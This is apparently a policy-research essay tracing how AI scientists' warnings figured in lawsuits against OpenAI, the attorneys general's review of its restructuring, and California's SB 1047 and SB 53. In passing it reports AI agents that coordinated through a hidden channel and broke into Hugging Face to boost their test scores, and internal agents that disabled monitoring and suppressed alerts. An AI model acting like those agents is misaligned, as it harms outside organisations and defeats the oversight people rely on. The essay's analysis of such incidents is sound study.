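Florida argued that its request was unusual because the defendants had "publicly endorsed it". It wrote that they had asked the government "to tie them to the mast". In a video, Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down.

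This argument is clever, but it goes beyond what the insiders said. In the words Florida quoted, Christiano described a risk but didn't recommend a court order. According to Slashdot, the essay and the letter call for enforced slowdowns of frontier development if necessary, which is a policy for the whole industry. Someone can want every developer to slow down together and still think it pointless or harmful to stop only one, particularly if a less careful competitor would take the lead. OpenAI's spokesperson made a version of this argument, saying the company wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Florida could reply that a company that believes its product may cause a catastrophe has no right to keep building it just because others are doing the same.

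OpenAI had announced a few days earlier that it was pausing the training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* (Downing, 2026) reports both the pause and Florida's use of OpenAI's own safety warnings as evidence. The pause could help Florida because it suggests that OpenAI thought the danger was real, but a judge may also see less need to forbid something the company has already stopped doing. Florida's best answer is that OpenAI could resume training whenever it liked.

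### Three suits in San Francisco

LASST, a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI the day after Florida filed its motion. Its case does not depend on predictions about where AI is heading. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law through the agents that attacked Hugging Face. LASST is seeking a court order against further unauthorised access, not damages.

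LASST relies mainly on OpenAI's own account of a hacking test, which the company ran without the filters meant to stop dangerous cyber activity. About 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face meant to obtain data that would improve their test scores. OpenAI calls the attack a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit". The two sides will probably dispute whether LASST can sue at all, since Hugging Face isn't a party to the case. LASST says it lost staff time and money because of the attack.

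LASST relies on AB 316, a California law that bars companies from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm on its own. According to Constantin, the complaint says that legislators passed AB 316 after warnings that AI could act outside human control. If that is right, the people who gave those warnings may have influenced this lawsuit more than anyone quoted in it, because they helped to remove one of OpenAI's possible defences. We would need the bill's history to establish whose warnings legislators heard and whether they would have passed it without them.

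The suit of 12 November is much more ambitious. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) says the suit aims to stop the development of advanced systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXSI. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups base their case on documented attacks by AI systems and on the companies' own statements that the technology could someday destroy humanity.

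Swenson cites Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" and Musk's remark about "civilization destruction" as examples of such statements, but doesn't say that the complaint quotes either. Swenson mentions no independent scientist or sworn declaration.

Outside scientists may eventually matter more in this case than in the other three. A judge can use logs and reports to decide whether agents broke into Hugging Face. But the nonprofits also allege that systems as capable as people could escape human control permanently, which can't be decided from logs. The nonprofits will probably need experts to explain why past incidents support that forecast, and those experts will face the same questions Russell did about where his numbers came from. The companies' admissions help less with this claim than they seem to, because a chief executive who puts the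 chance of disaster at one in four is giving an opinion, which may be no better grounded than Hinton's.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI four days later. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he accuses the company of endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and of deceiving people about safety. Bonta cites two OpenAI publications from the autumn. In the first, the company disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. The second, a research report, found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

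Bonta is therefore relying on OpenAI's own scientific work. The findings are far more specific than the claims in an open letter, and OpenAI would struggle to dismiss them as alarmism. OpenAI's spokesperson argued instead that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Boone's report names no outside scientist in the case.

If company research becomes the best evidence against companies, they have a reason to publish less of it. Outside scientists would then know less about what the newest models do, because they depend on those publications. Bonta's case partly addresses this problem, since he also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency. If a company hides a problem while promising safety and the problem is later discovered, the claim that it deceived people becomes stronger.

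### Rivals' researchers side with Anthropic

AI researchers have also supported a developer in court. In March 2026 Anthropic sued the US Defense Department, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk. The department did so after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. More than 30 OpenAI and Google employees signed, as individuals, an amicus brief supporting Anthropic. News reports listed Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, among the signatories.

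They argued that punishing a company for setting such limits would discourage people throughout the industry from speaking openly about AI's risks. They added that the department could have cancelled the contract and bought from another company if it disliked Anthropic's terms.

These signatories had a commercial reason to stay out of the case because their employers compete with Anthropic, so their support is more informative than support from Anthropic's own employees would have been. They also had something to gain, since a win for Anthropic would make it safer for their own companies to refuse military work. Unlike Christiano in Florida, they chose which case to join, which side to support and what to say.

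Later that month Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, finding that the government had probably retaliated against it for speaking publicly. The researchers' argument about open discussion fits that reasoning. But Anthropic had made the retaliation claim itself, so the judge could have reached the same result without reading the researchers' brief.

### Warnings, incidents and admissions

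Years of public warnings may have given the plaintiffs in these lawsuits evidence. Alternatively, their cases may rest on the hacking incidents and the companies' admissions, with the well-known names in the filings adding little.

Florida asked for much more in September than in June, though it was suing the same company over the same product. In June it neither quoted Hinton, Bengio or Russell nor asked the court to stop new models, even though the three had been warning about extinction for over three years. Their warnings therefore can't easily explain why Florida changed its request that summer. The attack on Hugging Face became public in July, and further incidents followed.

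However, the employees' letter, OpenAI's essay and Christiano's statement were also new. Florida's two filings aren't enough to separate the effect of the incidents from that of insiders' statements about them, some of which the incidents probably prompted. Uthmeier may also have had political reasons to ask for more.

Without the scientists, each case would lose something different. LASST would still have an attack and a law against hacking. California would lose OpenAI's research, but Boone reports no endorsement from an outside scientist in that case. Florida's June complaint would lose nothing from Hinton, but it would lose many of the health studies and much of its proof, from people like Leike, that OpenAI knew about the dangers.

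Florida's September motion best supports the first reading. The incidents show that OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' computers, but they don't by themselves establish the motion's claim that OpenAI is "capable of laying waste to global civilization". Someone has to explain how such break-ins could lead to a catastrophe on that scale, and the part of Christiano's statement that Florida quoted gives his belief without his reasons. A judge who took the claim seriously would want an expert to give those reasons under oath. If Florida called Christiano, OpenAI's lawyers could ask whether he supported the order Florida wanted and why he had joined the board of a company he thought so dangerous.

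The evidence so far favors the second reading for outside scientists. The distinction between warnings and admissions doesn't hold for insiders, because Leike's email was both.

A filing that doesn't mention famous scientists is still weak evidence that their warnings had no effect. Lawyers choose quotations that will hurt the defendant and survive an objection, so they would prefer Altman's words to Hinton's even if Hinton had persuaded their client to sue. Outside scientists may also have influenced the insiders. An OpenAI employee who signed a letter in July 2026 might have started to worry after hearing Hinton in 2023, and a complaint wouldn't show that. Testimony from the employees about what changed their minds could reveal this kind of influence, and so could emails between the scientists and the plaintiffs.

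It is also early for expert witnesses in these four cases. The oldest was six months old in December 2026, while Russell testified in court 21 months after Musk filed his federal complaint.

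## The case study of the attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

Musk's trial came too late to stop OpenAI from restructuring. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, could have stopped it. On 17 April 2025 Hinton, Russell and 33 others sent them a letter asking them to block the restructuring. Eighteen days later OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control of the company after all.

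That sequence makes this the most promising case for the view that scientists influenced OpenAI's restructuring, and a good one for process tracing. If the letter changed the outcome, Jennings and Bonta should not already have been pressing for nonprofit control when it arrived, someone involved in the decision would probably have mentioned the letter, and the final terms should include something that only its signatories had requested.

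### Why two states had power over OpenAI

A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors when they neglect its purpose, so the law leaves most enforcement to state officials. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. In OpenAI's case these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California law makes Bonta the main supervisor of charitable trusts. His power extends to nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers left open the extent of his authority, telling him in May 2025 that there was no point in arguing about it while the two sides were cooperating.

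Since 2019 the nonprofit had managed OpenAI's business through a subsidiary. Investors could earn returns up to a cap, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. In December 2024, OpenAI published a plan for a public benefit corporation to "run and control OpenAI's operations and business" (OpenAI, 2024). The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and pay for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

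Jennings and Bonta supervise charities, so the plan would have taken away most of their power over how OpenAI develops AI. Only shareholders can enforce a Delaware public benefit corporation's stated purpose, and no reported case shows that any have done so. Both officials therefore had a reason to resist the plan regardless of what any scientist thought of it.

### What the letter argued and requested

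Page Hedley, Sunny Gandhi of Encode and Tyler Whitmer of LASST did most of the drafting, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*. Hedley, a lawyer, had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, and LASST, a nonprofit, later sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The three made the letter public on 23 April under the title "Not For Private Gain", which comes from a phrase in OpenAI's founding documents.

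The signatories included three Nobel laureates: Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. Russell also signed, as did the Hugging Face AI researcher Margaret Mitchell, several law professors and ten former OpenAI employees, including Hedley. Bengio did not sign, although SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI staff and AI experts ask Attorneys General to block for-profit* (2025) listed him and four anonymous current employees as signatories. SiliconANGLE probably confused the letter with *A Right to Warn*, the 2024 employees' letter that Bengio endorsed.

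The group Not for Private Gain (2025) based its legal argument on OpenAI's own documents. The nonprofit's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and building AGI is only one way to pursue that purpose. The signatories cited *Oberly v. Kirby*, as Encode had, and argued that giving up control over AGI would so plainly threaten the charity's goals that it would be ultra vires, or beyond the corporation's legal powers.

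They agreed with Encode that no price could make up for the loss, and added that grants to hospitals and schools wouldn't serve the nonprofit's purpose, which is about AGI. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety nonprofit selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

OpenAI mainly argued that it needed far more money to pursue its mission and that investors wanted ordinary shares. The signatories answered that investors were complaining about the profit caps, and that this didn't explain why the nonprofit had to give up control. This was a good point, and OpenAI more or less conceded it in May, when it dropped the caps but left the nonprofit in control. The signatories also cited reports of rushed safety tests and broken promises to counter the argument that humanity would be better off if OpenAI reached AGI before its rivals.

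The letter's first main request was that the attorneys general demand answers to 13 questions, such as why safeguards that Altman had praised to Congress in 2023 had become obstacles by 2024. Its second was that they stop the restructuring and preserve six safeguards, including nonprofit control, the profit caps and the charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project. The signatories also wanted a more independent and better-resourced nonprofit board.

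### From the reversal to the agreements

On 5 May, OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, announced that the nonprofit would retain control. The for-profit business would still become a public benefit corporation. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to "hearing from civic leaders" and to talks with the two attorneys general.

OpenAI didn't name the civic leaders, but its lawyers gave a clue ten days later in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), a 13-page letter to Bonta. They were answering a petition from more than 50 California organisations, which had reached him eight days before the scientists' letter. The lawyers called the petitioners "civic and nonprofit leaders", and also used "civic leaders" for people OpenAI's new advisory commission would consult about charity. A Nobel laureate could count as a civic leader too, but the lawyers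 neither named Hinton nor responded to the letter he had signed. The closest they came was quoting the former employees' court brief as evidence that the 2019 structure had protected the mission.

The lawyers were much less polite about other critics. They told Bonta that OpenAI's most powerful detractors, many of whom would "massively profit if OpenAI falters", had sponsored a false narrative, and that the petition's legal positions echoed those of OpenAI's competitors. The lawyers named Musk nearly twenty times, as the journalist Garrison Lovely noted in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. Orson Aguilar, one of the petition's leaders, complained that OpenAI was implying that he and the other leaders were working with Musk. Not for Private Gain responded that none of its signatories worked for a competitor and that it had received no money from one.

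OpenAI's lawyers also accused the petitioners of wrongly claiming that the nonprofit would lose control of the core work. The claim fairly described the December plan when the petitioners wrote it, but OpenAI had since changed the plan.

Five of the letter's signatories and allies, mostly lawyers and advocates, did not think the new plan went far enough. Their follow-up, Not for Private Gain (2025), pointed out that even if the nonprofit chose the company's directors, Delaware law would still make those directors balance the mission against shareholders' interests. The group wanted the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, to include a duty to put the mission first. It also wanted the nonprofit to be able to enforce that duty, by firing directors or in some other way. Hinton, Russell and Mitchell did not sign the follow-up.

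Negotiations continued until October. On the 27th OpenAI and Bonta's office reached their agreement, and the next day Jennings announced that she wouldn't object either. Bonta kept the right to bring other cases, and in November 2026 he sued OpenAI over safety.

The table compares the main requests in the April letter with what the two states obtained.

| Request | Final terms | Result |
|---|---|---|
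| Stop the restructuring | OpenAI dropped its first plan, and both states accepted a revised one | Partly met |
| Keep the nonprofit in control | It appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model, but it no longer manages the business | Partly met |
| Put the mission before profit | Required only for safety and security decisions | Partly met |
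| Let attorneys general, directors and parties with a special interest enforce the mission | The attorneys general can enforce the nonprofit directors' duties and the agreements, which give outsiders no new rights | Partly met |
| Keep the profit caps | No caps | Not met |
| Keep the promise to stop competing and assist a safer project | The company will publish OpenAI's charter and use its principles, but the promise isn't in its certificate of incorporation | Partly met |
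| Reserve AGI for the nonprofit | The nonprofit gets access to the company's research and technology | Not met |
| Ensure that most nonprofit directors have no personal interest in the business | Most of the company's directors must be independent, as judged by the company's own board | Partly met |
| Remove any director who undermined the integrity of the board's decision | No such term | Not met |
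| Give the nonprofit board staff, money and information | The company must provide reasonable services and staff, and the safety committee's chair sees what the company's directors see | Partly met |
| Oversee the changes | Regular meetings, 21 days' notice of major changes, and outside experts at OpenAI's expense | Met |

Hedley, Whitmer and two colleagues count 20 concessions in Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The count overstates how much OpenAI gave up. California's agreement has 21 numbered terms before the clause in which Bonta promises not to object, including keeping OpenAI's headquarters in the state and training directors every year. Other terms preserve existing arrangements, such as the safety committee's power to halt releases. Hedley and colleagues also treat the company's adoption of the nonprofit's mission as an improvement on the December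 plan, but OpenAI had already promised it in that plan.

Overall, they are more restrained than the count suggests, calling the result "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI’s charitable mission". They particularly regret that the nonprofit won't govern AGI. They also worry that the nonprofit's control may be weak in practice, because all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board and so were mostly supervising themselves. Shareholders with two-thirds of the votes can also remove directors, though no more than a third of the board in any year. Experts and advocates quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* also doubted that the nonprofit would really be in charge.

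### Other explanations for the reversal

Both attorneys general were investigating months before the scientists wrote to them. Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024 after seeing news of the plan. That month she told OpenAI's lawyers that charitable assets shouldn't pass to private interests "without due consideration", according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024). She later disclosed the investigation in an amicus brief, according to *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* in Mealey's. Bonta's office wrote to OpenAI on 6 December to ask about its plan, the value of its assets and how it would transfer them, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025).

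Jennings's office says that from the beginning she wanted the nonprofit to keep control, and that OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" from her and Bonta. If so, the letter asked her for something she was already trying to get. OpenAI also credits the two offices. But both had an interest in giving this account, since Jennings is an elected official who benefits from taking credit, and in May OpenAI still needed her not to object.

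Her office also wrote its account a year after the review began. The published parts of her October 2024 letter concern assets and her right to review the deal, and so do the questions from Bonta's office that The Markup describes. Nothing public from either official before April 2025 shows a demand for nonprofit control. This is the best reason to think the open letter may have mattered, since control was its central request. A dated memo or a draft of the officials' demands could show whether they already wanted nonprofit control before the letter. But even if the idea came from outside their offices, it might have come from Encode, which had been arguing for nonprofit control since December 2024.

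Musk's lawsuit also put pressure on OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes the attorneys general as stepping in after he sued to challenge the plan. He had sued OpenAI before the plan became public, but he didn't ask the court to block it until November 2024, a month after Jennings began her review, so his suit is a poor explanation for her interest. It better explains OpenAI's willingness to compromise. In March 2025 the judge called his main claim a toss-up and offered an early trial, and a plan that left the nonprofit in control would have made OpenAI's position easier to defend.

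In February Musk had also offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. A week later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for its nonprofit, which could fend off a hostile takeover. Not for Private Gain cited this report in its follow-up. OpenAI therefore had a self-interested reason to give the nonprofit some control, and was reportedly considering how to do so, two months before Hinton signed the letter. This is the strongest public evidence that the letter wasn't decisive, although considering voting rights is a much smaller step than adopting the safety terms of October.

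The California petitioners wanted something different from the scientists. San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* announced a petition asking Bonta to halt the conversion until he had calculated the value of the nonprofit's assets, and then to make OpenAI transfer that amount to independent charities. OpenAI's lawyers answered the petition at length, so the company certainly noticed it.

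If the petition had an effect, it was most likely on the size of the nonprofit's stake. In January 2025 the press had reported a stake of about $30 billion for the nonprofit, and it ended up with 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion. Much of the increase came from OpenAI's rising valuation. The $30 billion was 9 to 19 percent of the company, depending on the valuation used, and the same share would have been worth roughly $45 billion to $95 billion by October. The rest of the increase may reflect the petition, the work of the financial advisers Jennings hired, or the need to compensate the nonprofit for the lost profit caps. The petitioners didn't get their second request, because the shares stayed with OpenAI's own nonprofit.

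Investors' deadlines explain the pattern of results in the table better than any of the public campaigns do. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reported that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese company SoftBank. A lawsuit from either state could have made OpenAI miss that date even if it eventually won. The deadline gave the attorneys general leverage, but it also gave OpenAI a reason to concede only what investors would accept.

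The results fit this explanation. OpenAI kept the nonprofit's right to choose directors, which investors could accept, and refused to keep the profit caps, which investors disliked. SoftBank's finance chief said of the May plan that "nothing has really changed". Altman said the plan worked well enough that investors were "happy to continue to fund us", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. Taylor called it "extremely close" to the existing structure. Hedley and colleagues also thought nonprofit control of AGI would have been hard to combine with selling shares to the public.

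The safety terms came later and may have had another cause. In September 2025, after several young people who had used ChatGPT died, Jennings and Bonta wrote to OpenAI's board. They called the deaths "unacceptable" and said that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely (MLex, 2025). WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* reported that they were especially concerned about children and teenagers. In its agreement with California the following month, OpenAI promised to keep reducing risks to teens, which wasn't among the requests in the April letter. The deaths would have given the two officials a reason to insist on safety terms even if nobody had written to them about AGI.

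### What the scientists added

Neither attorney general is known to have publicly credited the letter or any scientist who signed it. Delaware's announcement and California's agreement do not mention the letter or the scientists. In an interview with Delaware Public Media (2025), Jennings described her role as making sure that the charity's mission continued and that the nonprofit had enough money to fulfil it.

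If officials don't mention the letter publicly, that is only weak evidence that it didn't influence them, because officials seldom say who persuaded them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer initially estimates a 40 percent chance that the letter influenced them. If officials would publicly mention the letter 30 percent of the time when it had influenced them and 5 percent of the time when it hadn't, and they don't mention it, the observer should lower the estimate to about 33 percent.

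The charter is the most likely place to find a specific effect. A lawyer in Jennings's office described it as "one of the key concessions that we got". The April letter had asked for the charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it, and the California petition's announced requests did not include that promise. But Encode had emphasised the same promise in its brief for Musk's case, and any lawyer reviewing OpenAI would have found the charter on its website.

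The terms on directors' duties match the group's May follow-up even more closely. Its signatories asked for the certificate of incorporation to include a duty to the mission, and the final certificate does, though only for safety and security. They also asked for a power to fire directors, which OpenAI's lawyers confirmed to Bonta three days after the date of the follow-up. With so little time between the two, OpenAI had probably decided already. If the match reflects influence, it was the influence of the people who signed the follow-up, and none of the three well-known AI scientists did.

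Hinton, Russell and Mitchell added little to the substance of the April letter either. Its argument is about charity law and corporate control, and its evidence that AGI could be dangerous comes largely from Altman and OpenAI's own publications. Hinton appears in the text as someone who signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside Altman. Hart won his Nobel Prize for work on contracts, which is more relevant than work on neural networks to the question of who should control a company. The former employees, several of whom were AI researchers, knew OpenAI from the inside.

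The scientists probably helped the letter get attention. Obsolete put "Nobel Laureates" in its headline, and Newsday said three Nobel Prize winners backed the former employees. Goldman led with the former employees but named Hinton, Mitchell and Russell next. If Hinton hadn't signed, reporters would still have had two Nobel laureates and ten former insiders to write about, so he accounts for only part of the coverage.

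Hinton may have helped most by being independent of Musk. In a statement published with the letter, he said he was happy to see an effort to hold OpenAI to its mission "that does not involve Elon Musk". Bonta's office had just refused to let Musk sue in California's name, pointing out that he seemed to have a financial interest through xAI. Musk had also become politically toxic among Democrats, according to Obsolete, and both attorneys general are Democrats. A famous critic with no stake in a rival could have made it easier for them to oppose OpenAI without appearing to help Musk, as the political cover theory predicts. But the law professors and the 50 California organisations offered the same cover.

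Both states' terms give a role to one AI scientist, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. They name him as the first chair, under the new structure, of the safety committee that can halt OpenAI's releases. He already chaired the committee as a member of OpenAI's board, and he hadn't signed the letter.

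## Comparing bills that scientists supported and opposed

Zico Kolter had a place in the OpenAI agreements because of a position he already held. Fei-Fei Li, the scientist whose influence on California's lawmaking is easiest to document, also had an official role. She opposed SB 1047, the state's first bill on frontier AI, which Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and put Li and two others in charge of an expert group whose report shaped the law he signed a year later.

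Comparing bills can reveal weak claims of influence that look convincing when only one bill is considered. If the same people support two bills and only one becomes law, their support alone can't explain why it did.

### What SB 1047 required

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a safety plan and the ability to shut the model down, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess the risk of critical harm and take reasonable precautions. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

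Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors. The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for repeat offences.

On 7 August 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Lawrence Lessig, one of the co-signatories, is the law professor who later tried to file the former OpenAI employees' brief. They pointed out that companies wouldn't need a licence and would assess their own risks, and they particularly praised the bill's whistleblower protections. They predicted that removing its basic measures would look like an even clearer mistake within a year, when more capable models appeared.

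Li (2024) had published her objections the day before in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*. She argued that developers can't foresee every misuse of a model and that a compulsory "kill switch" would discourage programmers from building on open-source models. She also expected the bill to harm universities, and called its $100 million threshold arbitrary. LeCun opposed the bill as well, and Ng objected that it regulated a general technology instead of its harmful uses.

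Both sides' arguments had weaknesses. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) replied to Li that the shutdown rule applied only to models still under the developer's control, which removes most of her worry about open-source software. The four supporters flatly denied that start-ups would leave California, although none of them was an economist.

Li had a financial interest in the debate. TIME reported that her start-up had received money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was campaigning against the bill. But she offered in her essay to work with Wiener on a better bill, so she wasn't simply trying to stop regulation.

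Politicians and lobbyists quickly used the scientists to promote their positions. According to a note under Bengio's article, Senator Scott Wiener's office facilitated it. In a press release, the office also called Hinton and Bengio the two most cited AI researchers of all time. The day after Li's essay appeared, CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, promoted it in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. Eight members of Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill, and Fortune (2024) reported that they and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi sided with Li.

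Wiener wrote the bill months before the letter, so his use of Hinton's name isn't evidence that Hinton persuaded him. The state Senate had already passed the bill in May, so the letter could have influenced only the Assembly's vote in late August, the Senate's final vote on the amended text and the governor's decision.

### The veto

In September, employees of leading AI companies also asked Newsom to sign the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) named Hinton, Jan Leike and the head of legal at Musk's company xAI among the signatories. OpenAI opposed the bill, so any of its staff among the signatories were contradicting their employer.

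Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) named no scientist. He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people were using a system in high-risk settings.

Newsom's complaint about high-risk settings resembles Ng's argument, but Ng was far from the only person making it. NetChoice's coalition letter, *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), had told him that the bill's fundamental problem was regulating "model development instead of misuse". His complaint about expensive models overlaps with Li's criticism of the threshold, but her more distinctive points about kill switches, open-source software and universities do not appear in his veto message.

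The bill's focus on expensive models was probably not decisive. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold for computing power and applies most of its duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If he had been worried that smaller models would escape regulation, he should have objected to SB 53 at least as much.

On the day of the veto, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024) named Li, "the godmother of AI", as one of three experts who would help the state develop "workable guardrails". The others were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. In his veto message, Newsom criticized SB 1047 for lacking an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and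 his office asked the experts to produce one.

Newsom's choice of Li looks like political cover, because he had just rejected the best-known AI safety bill in the country and could now say that a famous scientist was working on a better one. Fortune (2024) noted that Li was a vocal opponent of the bill and that her start-up had raised $230 million. But she may not have gained the role by opposing SB 1047. According to the announcement, the state was building on a partnership with Stanford and Berkeley that followed a 2023 executive order, so Newsom had ties to her institute before Wiener introduced the bill. Li may have persuaded him, or he may have chosen her because they already agreed.

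### From Li's group to SB 53

The group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) in March 2025 and the final version in June. The report set out principles under the motto "trust but verify" and neither supported nor opposed any particular bill. This approach is close to what Pielke calls honest brokering.

Li's former opponents Bengio and Lessig reviewed the draft, and the report's account of AI's abilities and risks builds directly on an international scientific report that Bengio led. The group found that evidence on two of the risks, help for novices with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, had grown since the March draft. This partly confirms the supporters' August 2024 prediction.

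Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the draft report came out, as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. By 8 July, three weeks after the final report, he had added requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents. This timing is consistent with the report having influenced the bill.

The law's wording is even better evidence. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) begins with findings that credit the group with "sound principles", and several of them repeat the report's sentences almost word for word. One sentence in the report lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information-sharing as "key instruments to increase transparency", and the law repeats it but leaves out third-party evaluations. The table compares the report's main recommendations with the law and with the bill Newsom had vetoed.

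| Recommendation in the report | SB 53 as enacted | Already in SB 1047? |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers publish information about risks and safety practices | Large developers publish a safety framework and, for each new model, summaries of their risk assessments. Assessments of internal use go to the state in confidence | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers, perhaps even when no one has broken a law | Protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law's disclosure rules | Yes |
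| Have third parties evaluate models | Developers must describe how they use outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any | Yes, with compulsory audits |
| Make developers report incidents and let users report them too | Developers have 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Members of the public can also report | Partly, for developers only |
| Use thresholds that officials can update | A state department recommends changes each year, and the legislature decides | Yes, through a new state board |

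The last column is a reason to limit how much credit the group gets. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called it ironic that Li's group had produced recommendations that mostly matched the policies Newsom had just vetoed. Wiener already had the idea of protecting whistleblowers, but he needed a governor who would sign the bill. The report's most likely contribution was to make familiar ideas acceptable to Newsom, who would have found it awkward to reject a bill based on advice he had commissioned.

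The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) says that the law builds on the report's recommendations. It also includes a joint statement in which Li, Cuéllar and Chayes say the law "moves us towards" their principles. This praise is modest, but it is more informative than Russell's support because Li had opposed the earlier bill.

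Russell backed both bills. In a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, Russell repeated the 2024 letter's claim that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. He made much the same argument to Newsom in both years, so his support doesn't explain why Newsom signed only one of the bills.

### What the companies won

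SB 53 became considerably weaker between July and September 2025. In July the Assembly committee had agreed on amendments that required annual outside audits from 2030, citing the report's case for independent evaluation. Two months later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes that legislators had since made "to address opposition concerns". They had:

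- dropped the audits
- raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections
- taken away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers

This is better evidence of influence than any for Hinton, Bengio or Russell on these bills, because an official document attributes specific changes to the opponents' concerns, though it doesn't specify which opponent was responsible for which change. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, while Anthropic supported it.

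OpenAI may also have won a concession. On 11 August its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law lets the state accept compliance with equivalent federal rules, but only for incident reporting. The committee's July summary contains no such clause. Other companies also wanted to avoid duplicate rules, so the clause may not have come from Lehane's letter.

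The law's scope follows company practice more closely than the experts' advice. Inside Global Tech (2025) noted that the report cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's characteristics, such as its number of employees, because they might miss important companies. The committee added a revenue threshold anyway to protect small start-ups, and mentioned that Anthropic had recently proposed one of $100 million.

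Legislators therefore used the report where it helped them pass a bill and set it aside where companies objected strongly. The experts may still have got some of what they wanted on audits through other bills. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* reports that Newsom has signed two bills on third-party audits.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with the support of Hinton and Bengio. The bill required the largest developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and banned them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

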